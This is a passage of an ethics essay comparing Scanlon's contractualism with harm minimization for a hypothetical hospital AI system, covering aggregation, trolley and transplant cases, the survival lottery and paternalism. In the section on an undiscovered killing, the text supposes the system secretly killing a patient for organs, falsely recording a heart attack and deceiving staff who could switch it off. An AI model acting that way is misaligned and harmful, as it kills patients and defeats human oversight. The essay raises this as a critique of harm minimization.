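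Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar suggested a different way of describing the conflict between David's and Eva's claims. Kumar said that equivalent reasons "neutralize" each other, while Kamm preferred to say that they balance, because a neutralized reason is still a reason. In *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), Kamm argued that the parties to this dispute used different conceptions of pairwise comparison. Scanlon uses the idea of balancing in his 2025 paper, but he changes what the balanced reasons are for.

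### How reasons offset one another

Scanlon used to think the trouble with ignoring numbers was that it conflicted with common sense. He now thinks it conflicts with contractualism, because a principle has to be justifiable in light of everyone's reasons. Someone who compares her own reason with only the strongest opposing reason ignores most of the others.

He keeps the rest of the test, including its restriction to personal reasons, and supplements it with the ordinary fact that one person's reasons can add up. In his example, a father is deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife wants help with a project, and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Having both reasons to go home can affect whether the father has sufficient reason to stay.

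In Foot's case, the hospital first needs to know whether it *may* divide the drug:

1. David has a reason to reject a principle that permits this: he will die.
2. He must also consider what rejecting it would cost other people. Each of the five wants to live, which gives David five reasons not to reject the principle.
3. David's reason and one of those five offset each other, because they are equivalent.
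4. Four reasons against rejecting the principle remain, and David has nothing left to set against them. He cannot reasonably reject it, so the hospital may divide the drug.

It is harder to show that the hospital *must* divide the drug. One of the five has to be able to reject a principle that permits giving it all to David. Suppose that Eva is one of them:

1. Eva has a reason to reject the principle: she will die. The deaths of her four companions are not further reasons of hers.
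2. David's death is an equally strong reason not to reject it.
3. But if Eva rejects the principle, her companions will live as well, which lowers the cost of rejecting it. The reason of any one of them offsets David's.
4. Nothing remains on the other side, so Eva's reason is sufficient. Each of her companions can reject the principle in the same way. The hospital must divide the drug.

The argument also covers two groups, which the tie-breaking argument did not. Scanlon's example has four people on one rock and three on another. In general, suppose that a rescuer can save either $n$ people or $m$ people from the same harm. Someone in the group of $n$ has $n-1$ companions, whose reasons can offset those of the other group if

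$$n - 1 \geq m$$

Since these are whole numbers, this is the same as $n > m$. If the groups are the same size, a reason as strong as hers remains on the other side, so the rescuer may save either group.

Lotteries fail for a similar reason, if a chance of rescue counts in proportion to its size. Compared with saving the five outright, a weighted lottery would raise David's chance by 1/6 and lower the chance of each of the five by 1/6. David's reason to want the lottery offsets the reason one of the five has to refuse it, but the other four still have reason to refuse.

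### Whether the asymmetry changes any verdict

Scanlon admits that his view has a surprising asymmetry. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up because they all bear on what one person should do, but reasons for rejecting it do not, because no one person has all of them. Eva cannot add her companions' deaths to her own reasons for rejecting the principle, but she can use them to weaken the reasons against rejecting it.

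When everyone faces the same harm, this makes no difference to the verdict. Someone in the larger group can reject the principle exactly when $n > m$, the same condition under which saving the larger group leaves less total harm. A critic may reasonably say that Scanlon's argument still adds up harms, only indirectly. Scanlon has a good answer for David, who does have to consider all five people's reasons when he decides. The answer is weaker for Eva, because letting her companions' reasons cancel David's has the same effect as letting them support hers.

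The asymmetry does affect who has a complaint. If the hospital gave the drug to David, it would wrong each of the five, since each could reject the principle it acted on. A harm-minimizing agent would count the choice as a mistake because it led to four unnecessary deaths, but would not have to think it wronged anybody. Scanlon, following Kumar, uses the number of people wronged to explain Kamm's observation that failing to save the larger group is a greater wrong the larger the group is. Zhang instead holds that each person's claim grows stronger as the group grows, but Scanlon finds it implausible that being stranded on a rock with others could strengthen anyone's objection to drowning.

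With unequal harms, the asymmetry could occasionally change a verdict. Suppose the hospital can prevent either paralysis of both legs in one patient, a harm of 50, or paralysis of one leg in each of three patients, a harm of 20 each. Harm minimization requires treating the three, since 60 is more than 50. Each of the three has two companions, whose reasons together come to 40. If those reasons can partly offset the one patient's 50, only 10 remains. That is less than the 20 each of the three has at stake, so each can reject a principle that permits treating the one. If a reason must be offset completely or not at all, the 50 is not offset, none of the three can reject the principle, and the hospital may treat either the one or the three. Scanlon doesn't say which kind of offsetting he has in mind. A fourth patient with one leg at risk would remove the disagreement, because each of the four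 would have companions whose reasons came to 60, enough to offset the 50 completely.

### When the harms are unequal

The bilateral reading had trouble with unequal harms long before its replacement did. Suikkanen points out that the bilateral reading seems to require saving one person from death rather than millions from permanent blindness or paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, based on Parfit's work, in which either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years or a million people will suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has a slightly stronger objection than any of the million, so the bilateral reading requires sparing her. A contractualist can reply that objections this close in strength are effectively equal, which would let the numbers break the tie. But a day of agony is a serious harm even when it follows a century of agony.

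Scanlon's 1998 solution was to group harms into broad categories of seriousness and to let a lesser harm count against a greater one, with numbers taken into account, only if the lesser harm is serious enough to be *relevant* to the greater. For example, paralysis is relevant to death, but a headache is not. Zhang objects that this labels the distinction without explaining it. If several cases of paralysis can together tie with a death, a contractualist has to explain why enough headaches cannot.

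Parfit thought that Scanlon had misdiagnosed the utilitarian's mistake, which was to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed, not to count numbers. In one of his cases, Jack will die at 30 and several other people will live to 70. Doctors can give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others 5. Parfit finds it plausible to help Jack even if there are twenty or more others, because he would otherwise be so much worse off than them. In a second case, Jack and all the others will die at 30, and the doctors can give Jack 40 more years or give everyone, including Jack, 5. The bilateral reading favours giving Jack the 40 years even against a million others, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false.

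Parfit would prefer to help everyone in the second case even if there were only six others. Seven people would then gain 35 years in total, fewer than the 40 Jack could have had, so an agent that counted lost years as harm would give Jack his 40. Parfit's view therefore lets the number of people matter but still differs from harm minimization. He wanted Scanlon to let people object on behalf of a group and to give their objections more weight the worse off they are. Scanlon has since allowed numbers to matter, but he still requires every objection to be personal.

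Scanlon's counterbalancing reading requires an exchange rate, such as how many cases of paralysis offset one death. He has no general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones, and he says he knows of no satisfactory one from anyone else. The hospital's harm table includes a stipulated rate, so we can see how much depends on relevance.

Suppose the hospital can either spare one patient a harm of 60 (paralysis of both legs with some lasting pain) or spare 10,000 patients a harm of 0.01 each (about two and a half hours' delay to a minor treatment, according to the table). Helping the one patient leaves a total harm of 100, and preventing the delays leaves 60. The harm-minimizing agent therefore prevents the delays, and would do so whenever more than 6,000 patients faced them.

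If each delay counts as a reason with a weight of 0.01, the counterbalancing contractualist agent also helps the 10,000 delayed patients instead of the paralysed patient. Her reason, with a weight of 60, offsets 6,000 of theirs and leaves 4,000 against her. Any one of the delayed patients can reject a principle that permits helping her, because the other 9,999 have reasons with a combined weight of 99.99, which more than offset hers.

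| Standard | One death or five | One harm of 60 or 10,000 of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm minimization | requires saving the five | requires sparing the 10,000 |
| Contractualism, bilateral | permits either | requires sparing the one |
| Contractualism, counterbalancing, delays relevant | requires saving the five | requires sparing the 10,000 |
| Contractualism, counterbalancing, delays irrelevant | requires saving the five | requires sparing the one |

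Once Scanlon lets reasons offset one another, then, only relevance separates the two standards in cases like this.

Parfit's extra weight for the worse off would also separate them, but only up to a point. If the harm to the patient facing paralysis counted double, it would come to 120, and the hospital would help her unless there were more than 12,000 delayed patients. Parfit could accept that limit, since he thought it too extreme to favour the worst off however many others would be harmed.

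### The Transmitter Room

Scanlon's best-known example of irrelevant harms is the Transmitter Room. Jones is working at a television station when equipment falls on his arm and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting, for fifteen minutes, a World Cup final that millions of people are watching. If enough of them are enjoying the match, a utilitarian must leave Jones where he is. On the bilateral reading, the station must free him because no viewer's disappointment compares with his pain.

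Scanlon now thinks that he was right about Jones but wrong to justify that conclusion by banning aggregation. His new explanation starts with the viewers' strongest claim, which is something like an appeal to a promise. The company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it or planned their evening around it. Scanlon thinks that relieving Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint that expectation. The company's obligations to the viewers therefore lapse for those fifteen minutes, leaving no reasons of this kind to add up. If relieving Jones's pain justifies breaking an assurance, Scanlon argues, it also justifies interrupting the enjoyment of people who were promised nothing.

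The viewers' reasons still count in some decisions. When the company needs to interrupt the service for routine maintenance, it should choose a time when few people are watching. The hospital's delays could work the same way. When the system chooses a night to service a scanner, it should pick the one that delays the fewest patients, as a harm-minimizing agent also would, but such delays would not count when a patient was about to lose the use of her legs. A contractualist agent therefore has to keep small harms in its records and determine which of them matter for each decision.

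But Scanlon's argument about the viewers' assurance seems to assume what it needs to show. Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to disappoint *one* viewer. The example was supposed to settle whether it is also a sufficient reason to disappoint millions of them, and a utilitarian will say that it isn't. Scanlon can reply that each viewer's claim lapses separately, before anyone starts to count, but this only restates his conclusion without giving the utilitarian a reason to accept it.

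### Whether relevance assumes a moral answer

Relevance depends on the size of the harm, but also on how people are related and what decision they face. Relevance is therefore a moral question, as Scanlon concedes, and contractualism should be able to answer it on its own.

It's hard to see how it could do so in the hospital. Take a principle that lets the system ignore short delays whenever somebody faces paralysis. Each delayed patient has a slight objection to it. If the system compares objections one at a time, the principle survives. If it lets slight objections accumulate, 10,000 of them defeat it. The system therefore needs to know whether slight objections accumulate before it can test the principle, and that is what the principle was meant to tell it. (Asking which principle people would favour before they knew their own position would avoid the circle, but it would turn the question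 into one about risk.)

Adams (2001) raised a similar objection before Scanlon relied so heavily on relevance. Adams wrote that claims about which reasons are relevant, and how strongly they support a conclusion, are "morally normative claims". He thought this would not be a serious worry if Scanlon were offering only a criterion for telling right from wrong, but Scanlon also wants to explain what wrongness is.

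A hospital's AI system may need only the criterion. Its developers could list which harms are relevant to which, and if the list were good, the system would treat the patient facing paralysis and let the others wait. The system would then depart from harm minimization because of the list, which would come from the developers' moral judgment. Critics who think that justifiability adds nothing have a stronger case here than in Foot's example, where Scanlon derives a requirement to save the five from equal reasons, without a list.

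Zhang tries to do without the list by distinguishing the *justification* of a rule from the *adjudication* done under it. When people justify a rule, only the personal reasons of individuals count, but those individuals may have good reasons to want a rule that requires rescuers to consider numbers. They care about how others treat them as well as about their own well-being, and a person in the larger group may want the rescuer to give her claim equal consideration. Zhang thinks a headache is different because someone's interest in avoiding one is too trivial to count against another person's survival. On this view, numbers can matter even though no group can object as a group. The argument still depends on what counts as equal consideration for someone with a headache, and a harm-minimizing agent would say that it gives the headache equal consideration by weighing it according to how bad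 it is.

### Objections to limited aggregation

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) examines the general view, which Scanlon and Zhang now share, that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of mild headaches can. The usual version counts a claim only if it's close enough in strength to the claims it competes with. Tomlin objects that this version becomes incoherent when groups contain claims of different strengths.

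Suppose that paralysis of one leg (a harm of 20) is relevant to paralysis of both legs (50) but not to death (100). The hospital can save ten people from losing the use of one leg, a total of 200, or three people from losing the use of both, a total of 150, so it saves the ten. Now suppose one more person joins the group of ten, and she will die without treatment. If relevance depends on the most serious harm anyone faces, the ten people's claims no longer count. Adding her therefore lowers her group's total from 200 to 100, and the hospital saves the other three instead.

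The alternative is to compare each claim only with the claims on the other side. The claims of the ten people who would each lose a leg then count again, because the worst harm on the other side is paralysis of both legs, and the hospital saves the larger group, including the dying woman. But suppose ten more people, each about to lose one leg, join the group of three. This method is then hard to reconcile with equal consideration, because it ignores their claims, which compete with a death, but fully counts the same claims from the ten people in the dying woman's group.

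The same assumptions can also give the hospital circular preferences. It would save three people from paralysis of both legs (a total harm of 150) rather than one from death (100), and eight people from paralysis of one leg (160) rather than the three. Yet it would save the one from death rather than the eight, because paralysis of one leg is not relevant when a life is at stake. If all three options are available at once, every choice is worse than some other by the system's own standard. Its designers would have to add a rule to break the cycle, whereas a harm-minimizing agent would save the eight.

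Steuwer has tried to save limited aggregation with a view he calls Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, which balances individual claims against one another, starting with the strongest. He thinks the idea behind limited aggregation is worth saving because a decision about whom to rescue should also respect the people left behind. In the hospital case, those people include the patient who would lose the use of her legs so that 10,000 others could be seen two and a half hours sooner.

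## Harming one person to save several

When the hospital in Foot's example divides its drug among five patients, the sixth dies of an illness he already had. In other cases, saving five people means killing someone who would otherwise have lived. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, a paper in moral philosophy, compares two such cases. In Transplant, five children are dying of organ failure, and a surgeon can save them only by removing the vital organs of another child, Bugsy. In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and in the usual version somebody can switch it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. Most people would switch the trolley but not operate on Bugsy. The paper examines whether attacking someone directly differs in itself from harming her as a side effect, or whether the two just tend to carry very different probabilities of harm and benefit.

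Both cases score the same as Foot's on the harm scale, with 100 for one death and 500 for five. A harm-minimizing agent must switch the trolley and take the organs, unless other harms add to the total.

Contractualism does no better at first. Suppose Hugo is in hospital for a knee operation, and his organs would save five other patients. He objects to a principle that lets the hospital system kill him, because he will die. Each of the five has the same objection to a principle that forbids it. On the bilateral reading, these objections tie, so the system may kill Hugo or spare him. On the counterbalancing reading, one patient's objection offsets Hugo's and the other four remain, so the system must kill him, by the same argument that required the hospital to divide a drug among five patients.

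Like Ana, he can't appeal to a right, but he could say that the hospital would be treating him as a store of spare parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualists could make a similar point about torture, which affronts a person's dignity in a way that the same injuries from a lightning strike do not. But on the counterbalancing reading, this further objection would have to outweigh four deaths, and the person on the sidetrack might also feel affronted.

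A traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids aiming at an innocent person's death, even as a means, but sometimes permits causing it as a side effect. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon rejected the doctrine, using Thomson's Loop case. In that case, the sidetrack curves back to the main line, so the trolley will still reach the five unless the one person's body stops it. Most philosophers who discuss the case would switch the trolley anyway, although the encyclopedia notes that people's intuitions vary with how it is presented. Scanlon thinks the transplant is wrong because anyone who might ever need a doctor, not just the six people in the case, could reject an exception to a doctor's duty to aid her patients.

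### Grey's organ

Scanlon develops this ground in his 2025 paper, in response to an example of Parfit's in which nobody kills anyone. In Case One, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think the gift would be admirable but not required.

Parfit thought contractualists could not agree, because of what he called the *Greater Burden Claim*: it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. White therefore seems able to reject any principle that lets Grey refuse. The same reasoning would apply to Grey's money, time and energy whenever someone else would gain significantly more from them than he would lose.

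Scanlon replies that Parfit has compared only the effects of one act. His own comparison concerns life under a general principle:

1. White's reason to reject a principle that lets people keep their organs is that he wants to be able to demand an organ when it would give him more years than it gives its owner.
2. The opposing reason is the wish for stable possession of one's own organs. White has this reason too, since under a general principle everyone is a potential donor as well as a potential recipient.
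3. If White could take Grey's organ, the next person with more to gain could take it from White, who could not count on any particular number of years.
4. White's reason to reject the principle is therefore much weaker than it looked. Scanlon thinks it is insufficient, though he allows that others may dispute this.

Suppose Grey would lose five years and White would gain twenty, but each year there is a one-in-five chance that somebody with a better claim takes the organ. White can then expect to complete only about four of his twenty years. Scanlon compares White's mistake to that of someone in Kant's example who wants a loan and wants false promises of repayment to be permissible. If everybody were permitted to make such promises, nobody would lend money on the basis of one. A duty to pull a drowning person out of a pond doesn't have this problem, because a rescue is worth just as much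 to someone who may have to rescue another person later.

However, the years White loses go to someone who gains even more, so each transfer still reduces the total harm. White's reason to accept the principle that protects Grey, if he has one, is that he wants to be able to rely on his own body and plan a life around it.

Hugo has more at stake than Grey, since he would lose his whole life, and he can give the same reason. The person on the sidetrack might give it too. But runaway trolleys are rare and people can stay off railway tracks, whereas there are always patients who need organs and nobody can avoid the risk of being used as a donor. A principle that permits switching a trolley therefore reduces people's security much less than one that permits the transplant, in Loop as well as in the ordinary switch case. The drawback of this explanation is that it depends on how often such dangers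 arise. If runaway trolleys were as common as organ failure, it would be much harder to permit the switch and forbid the transplant on these grounds.

### The survival lottery

Everyone also has a reason to want protection from organ failure. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris described a scheme that would provide it. Everyone receives a number. Whenever doctors could save two or more dying patients with transplants but have no organs from natural deaths, a computer randomly picks the number of a suitable donor, whom the doctors kill so that they can give the organs to the patients.

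Harris argued on behalf of two dying patients, Y and Z. They accept that killing innocent people is wrong but point out that they are innocent too, and that the usual ban favors the lives of the fortunate over those of the unfortunate. They think that objecting to the lottery because it involves killing begs the question, since refusing to save them may also be killing.

If 5 people in every 100,000 die each year for lack of an organ, and one donor can save five patients, a lottery that chose donors to be killed would reduce the deaths to 1 in 100,000. On the harm scale, each person's expected harm would fall from 0.005 a year to 0.001. Before the draw, everyone would be safer with the lottery, and everyone would have a stronger objection to going without it than anyone would have to adopting it.

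Harris saw an objection much like Scanlon's, that anyone who may kill A to save two people must accept that others may in turn kill him to save two more. He called this the most promising objection, but thought it paradoxical when the lottery would give everybody a better chance of reaching old age. The figures support him, since a patient who gains twenty years from a transplant runs about a 1-in-5,000 chance of being picked during that time. That risk takes away almost none of her gain, whereas in Case One the possibility of losing the organ could take away most of White's.

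*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends an ex post approach to risk. But judging the lottery ex post doesn't protect the donor. She will die, and so will each of the patients if there is no lottery. Before anyone mentions security, the verdicts are as follows:

| Standard | Verdict on the lottery |
|---|---|
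| Harm minimization | requires it |
| Contractualism, ex ante | requires it |
| Contractualism, ex post and bilateral | permits it |
| Contractualism, ex post and counterbalancing | requires it |

Many people's judgments don't follow the odds in such cases. The encyclopedia discusses a pair of examples from Kamm. In the first, a city lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the second, the city forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see whenever the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although both kill one person for every five they save. The lottery resembles the second policy because somebody has to go and fetch a particular person.

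### Whether insecurity is one more harm

Harris considered the objection that people would live in fear of being selected. He answered that the chance of selection might be smaller than the chance of dying on the roads, a risk that doesn't frighten most people, and that lives might well be more secure under the lottery.

They would be safer, but they would lose the justified confidence that Scanlon means by security. People accept a small risk of death for the convenience of driving. They could just as reasonably accept an extra 4-in-100,000 risk in return for the assurance that no one will kill them for their organs.

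A defender of harm minimization can also reject the lottery, because insecurity is itself a harm. For every 100,000 people, the lottery reduces deaths from five to one and total harm by 400, or 0.004 per person. If living under the lottery causes each person more than 0.004 of distress a year, the lottery increases total harm. A day of severe pain counts as 1, so 0.004 is equivalent to less than six minutes of severe pain. Living under a survival lottery would probably cause most people more distress than that.

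Fear has a similar effect when a hospital kills patients like Hugo without a lottery. Each killing saves a net four lives. If the hospital treats 50,000 people a year and one in 10,000 dies because they are too afraid to come in, fear causes five more deaths a year.

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agreed with Harris about killing and letting die but thought the lottery failed on utilitarian grounds, because people who can count on a new heart have less reason to look after the old one. Careful people would bear more of the risk, since the draw would presumably leave out people whose damaged organs were of little use. Harris wanted to exclude patients who had brought their illness on themselves. Singer doubted that anyone could identify them, because sugar, eggs, careless driving, coal mining and the stress of running a company might all contribute. Society would have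 to either let imprudent people benefit at the expense of prudent ones or regulate almost everything people did.

Singer was right about the incentive, but on the figures above the need for organs would have to rise fivefold before the lottery killed as many people as organ failure kills without it. If each donor saved only two patients, the minimum in Harris's scheme, the need would only have to double. Singer's point about careful people means that the lottery might not improve everyone's prospects. Suppose half the population has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of fatal organ failure, the other half has a chance of 9 in 100,000, and only the healthy half can be donors. The lottery raises the healthy half's risk of death from 1 to 2 in 100,000 and reduces the other half's from 9 to zero. Healthy people have an ex ante objection to the lottery, but the others have a stronger objection to going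 without it, so an ex ante contractualist agent that considers only these risks must still run the lottery.

Security could change that verdict. Someone can reject the lottery if her reason to want assurance outweighs an expected harm of 0.004 a year, which is the same threshold fear has to pass if everyone's risk is the same. But fear and the reason to want assurance don't always go together. Harris suggested that a long period of "education or propaganda" might remove people's abhorrence of the lottery. If it did, the harm-minimizing agent would have no case against the lottery, and it would have a reason to supply the propaganda. People who had lost their fear would still have no more assurance than before, and just as much reason to want it.

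This reason has limits as well. If organ failure killed 5 people in every 100 each year, the lottery would reduce each person's expected harm by 4 a year, a thousand times as much. Keeping the assurance would then mean many more deaths, and someone might reasonably prefer the lottery. Harris imagined a planet whose people had such a lottery and regarded anyone who resisted selection as a murderer. He thought we could respect their morality. Scanlon doesn't say how large the reduction in harm must be to outweigh security, and the planet's practice isn't obviously wrong under his theory.

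### A killing nobody discovers

The harm-minimizing agent's objections to killing patients have depended on people finding out. Now suppose that the hospital system can kill Hugo, record a heart attack and never do such a thing again. If $p$ is the chance that someone discovers the killing and $D$ is the harm the discovery would cause, the system kills Hugo whenever

$$100 + pD < 500$$

If the scandal would scare enough people away from hospitals to cause a hundred deaths, then $D$ is 10,000 and the system kills him whenever the chance of discovery is below 4%. It can also lower that chance by hiding the evidence better, and the staff who could switch it off are among the people it would need to deceive.

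*Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, suggests that people never really accept the assumptions in such examples. They know that letting doctors kill for organs would be a very bad idea from any point of view, consequentialist or otherwise, and no stipulation changes their minds. A commenter complained that stipulating that "you just know" what will happen assumes away the entire problem of calculating an expected value. Such doubt is wise for a surgeon who thinks she has found the perfect opportunity. It could also help a designer, who might forbid the system to rely on its own estimate of $p$. But a system that does rely on its estimate will sometimes find that $p$ is low, and the estimate may be correct.

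If rule utilitarianism collapses into judging single acts, it would also require the system to kill Hugo when discovery is unlikely. Scanlon appeals to security to avoid that collapse. If doctors accepted a principle that allowed undetectable killings, even a patient who had woken safely from every previous operation would have no grounds for confidence before the next one.

According to Scanlon, his theory would collapse only if nobody could reasonably reject an exception covering every case in which the benefit to others exceeds the harm to the victim. He argues that people can reject so general an exception as long as security has some weight. This argument succeeds, but it establishes only that judging principles and judging acts must sometimes give different answers. They differ over Hugo only if security outweighs the lives that the exception would save, and deciding whether it does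 requires a separate judgment about how strong people's reasons are.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, doubts that security of this kind should count at all. Legislators can consider what would happen if everyone followed a law, because enforcement and acceptance ensure that most people will. Someone deciding how to treat another person has no reason to assume that others accept her principle. Murphy thinks the effects of general acceptance, such as the anxiety people would feel under a principle that permitted forced sacrifice, are irrelevant to whether she can justify her act. Killing Hugo in secret would cause no such anxiety, so it seems odd to tell him that the hospital must spare him because of it.

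Murphy prefers principles for "cases like this in circumstances like these". But if the principle covers only this case, Hugo's objection to dying must again be weighed against five others just like it, so he needs another reason, and Scanlon's paper suggests one. Scanlon says that privacy needs conventions to define it, but that people have reason to want each individual they deal with to accept a ban on killing them, however many others accept it. Hugo therefore has reason to want *this* surgeon, or this machine, not to be one that would kill him when it could get away with it. That reason doesn't depend on what would happen if every surgeon did the same.

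### One disposition in many copies

A developer could install the same AI system in a thousand hospitals, and every copy would do the same thing in a given situation. Murphy's objection is weaker here because the developer can assume compliance. She resembles a legislator, and the effects of general acceptance are the effects of her product.

The harm-minimizing agent's calculation changes as well. Suppose each of the thousand copies has one opportunity a year to kill a patient and save five, with a 1% chance of discovery. Once people discover one killing, they will realise that every copy is willing to kill. Fear then keeps patients away from all thousand hospitals and causes ten deaths at each, a total harm of 1,000,000. If each copy judges its own act separately, what it does depends on what it expects of the others:

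| What the other 999 copies do | Harm one more killing prevents | Expected harm it adds through discovery | What this copy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill | 400 | 10,000 | spares its patient |
| Always kill | 400 | less than 1 | kills its patient |

In the second row, somebody is almost certain to discover one of the other killings, so one more hardly changes the risk of discovery. Each copy would be minimizing harm given what the others did, but together they would cause a disaster. A thousand killings would prevent a harm of 400,000 and cause one of nearly 1,000,000. A developer or program that compares *policies* will choose never to kill.

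The two standards are now much closer. The harm-minimizing agent has a reason to be trustworthy in general, and it cannot treat its own copy as an exception, because any exception it makes applies to every copy. In effect it is a rule consequentialist, choosing the rule whose general adoption has the best results. Parfit argued that rule consequentialism and the best version of contractualism coincide. According to the encyclopedia, his argument relies on letting people reject principles on impersonal grounds, for instance because another principle would do more good overall. Scanlon's theory allows only personal reasons, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

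The two agents can still act differently when killings are likely to stay secret. If the chance of discovering each killing were one in ten million, a thousand killings a year would add an expected harm of 100 through discovery and prevent 400,000. The harm-minimizing agent's best policy would be to kill whenever concealment was that good. Such a policy would be hard to keep secret, since anyone who inspected the program might find it, but that risk would be the agent's only objection to it. Patients could reject the policy however well the copies concealed the killings.

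The standards might also disagree about a policy that everyone knew about. If the public accepted a survival lottery without fear, and the lottery saved lives, a harm-minimizing agent would have to run it in every hospital. A contractualist agent would have to decide whether people could reasonably reject it, which depends on how much the assurance that nobody will kill them is worth compared with a slightly better chance of a long life.

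## Overriding a person's refusal

Killing Hugo would benefit other people, but hospitals also override patients' wishes to benefit the patients themselves. Suppose Ruth has an infection that has a 20% chance of killing her if untreated. Treatment would cure her but cause two days of severe pain. Ruth is thinking clearly and understands the odds. She has spent years in and out of hospitals and would rather take her chances at home, so she refuses. The hospital system could have her sedated and treated anyway.

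Ruth's expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 if she goes home and 2 if the system treats her by force. The harm-minimizing agent must therefore override her refusal if doing so causes less than 18 in further harm. At exactly 18, it may do either. Her distress could add 18, but only if it were as bad as eighteen days of severe pain. Lost trust could also add 18 if 1,800 people heard about Ruth and each became wary enough of hospitals to run an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death. No trust would be lost if nobody heard about her.

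A defender of harm minimization might instead count lost control as a harm in itself, of size $w$. If $r$ is the risk of death without treatment, the agent then overrides a refusal like Ruth's whenever

$$100r > 2 + w$$

With $w = 30$, the system sends Ruth home, but it would override her refusal if her risk of death rose above 32%. Groll argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that someone can disrespect a person's will even while doing what he wills because he wills it. This system may do that, since it treats Ruth's refusal as one quantity among others and follows it only because it is large enough today. To follow the refusal of a patient who is certain to die without treatment, the system would need a $w$ of at least 98. It would then let one patient die if that were the only way to stop someone from forcing treatment on two others. Yet someone can think that doctors must not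 force treatment on a dying patient without thinking that forced treatment is nearly as bad as death.

### When one person has both objections

Unlike Ana's case, Ruth's involves no other patient. Ruth can object to a principle that permits the override, because she will be in pain and will not get to decide. She can also object to a principle that forbids it, because she may die. The dispute over whether the number of people affected matters is irrelevant, since only one person has anything at stake.

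If the harm table measured the strength of her objections, contractualism would require the override, since 20 is more than 2. Judging ex post would require overriding even more refusals. If many patients refuse treatment, some will die, and each of them has an objection of 100 to the principle of respecting refusals, while nobody treated by force has an objection greater than 2. The agent would have to override refusals even when the risk of death was 1 in 10,000, even though the harm-minimizing agent would send the patient home at that risk. So a contractualist agent that measures objections by the harm table can be more paternalistic than a harm-minimizing one.

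Scanlon does not accept as it stands the natural reply that patients who refuse treatment cannot complain about the result, because they chose it.

### The value of having a choice

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) uses the name "Forfeiture View" for the idea that a person who knowingly passes up a safe option gives up her complaint about what follows. One of his examples, set in the city that is removing hazardous waste, is close to Ruth's case. A woman who has heard the warnings considers her age and condition and decides that working on an outdoor project is worth the danger. She has not been foolish, and she seems fully responsible for what happens to her.

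Scanlon agrees that she has no complaint but denies that her decision is the fundamental reason. Another resident hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks pass. He has no complaint either, although he never decided to take a risk. In both cases, this is because the city gave them the opportunity to avoid the danger, under good conditions, and did enough to protect them. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) explains this by distinguishing *having* a choice from *making* one. He argues that what matters is why people want outcomes to depend on their choices, and he rejects the view that people have a basic moral power to make outcomes legitimate by consenting to them.

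Scanlon gives three kinds of reason for valuing a choice, which he developed further in his 1998 book. The first is instrumental. A diner who orders for himself is more likely to get food he enjoys, unless he can't read the menu. The second is representational. A husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because the gift then expresses his feelings. The third is symbolic. Teenagers whose mothers pick their clothes may feel humiliated, because people expect someone their age to choose. Having a choice can also be bad for someone. In Scanlon's example, it would have been better for Sophie if the guard had decided which of her two children would live.

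In his 2019 lecture *Health Care and Responsibility*, Scanlon says that instrumental reasons seem to favour paternalism, while expressive and symbolic reasons can count against it. For Ruth, even the instrumental reasons are mixed, because the hospital knows more about the infection but she knows more about what another stay would be like for her. Her decision also expresses how she wants to live with a risk of dying, and overruling her would mark her as less competent than other adults.

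Scanlon does not oppose all paternalism. In 1986 he listed four conditions under which a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified:

1. People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
2. The circumstances seriously undermine the choice as a way of avoiding that loss.
3. People lose little by being unable to express themselves through the choice.
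4. The tendency to choose badly is widespread, so the law does not treat any particular group as inferior.

He thinks seat-belt rules take almost nothing of value from people, though he knows others disagree. In the hospital, a limit on how often patients can give themselves morphine through a pump would probably meet all four conditions. Both agents could impose it. Ruth's case arguably meets the first condition but not the others, since she is calm and well informed, cares about the decision, and is choosing differently from most patients.

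Scanlon rejects the Forfeiture View, so Ruth can refuse treatment and still have a claim to it later. If she gets worse at home and comes back, the hospital can't tell her that she gave up her right to care. Scanlon says that even someone who recklessly walks into the contaminated area keeps her claim to rescue, unless a justified policy removes it. He allows some such policies. For example, if kidneys are scarce, a hospital might announce that certain behaviour will make people less eligible for a transplant, which would deter the behaviour and leave people some control over their chances. But he rejects the general idea that people lose their claim to care whenever they could have avoided the injury, since people could avoid many injuries by never walking near traffic.

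### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

None of this shows that Ruth's reasons for wanting control outweigh a 20% risk of death. Another patient, Oscar, might say he would want the hospital to treat him even if he refused at the time. If Oscar's reasons are good, they seem to count against letting Ruth refuse.

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon distinguishes two questions that are easy to run together. He discusses them in connection with Parfit's case of the organ that would give someone else more years of life, but they apply to medical refusals too:

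- Thinking only of himself, does a person have sufficient reason to give up the power to refuse?
- Is that reason also sufficient to reject a principle that lets *other* people keep the power to refuse?

If the answer to the first question is no, so is the answer to the second, but a yes leaves the second open. Oscar may have sufficient reason to give up the power, and Ruth may have sufficient reason to keep it. Oscar is free to make arrangements for himself, but he can't make that choice for Ruth. If he rejects the principle that protects her, he takes away an option she could reasonably prefer. She can also object because she wants to decide for herself between two reasonable choices.

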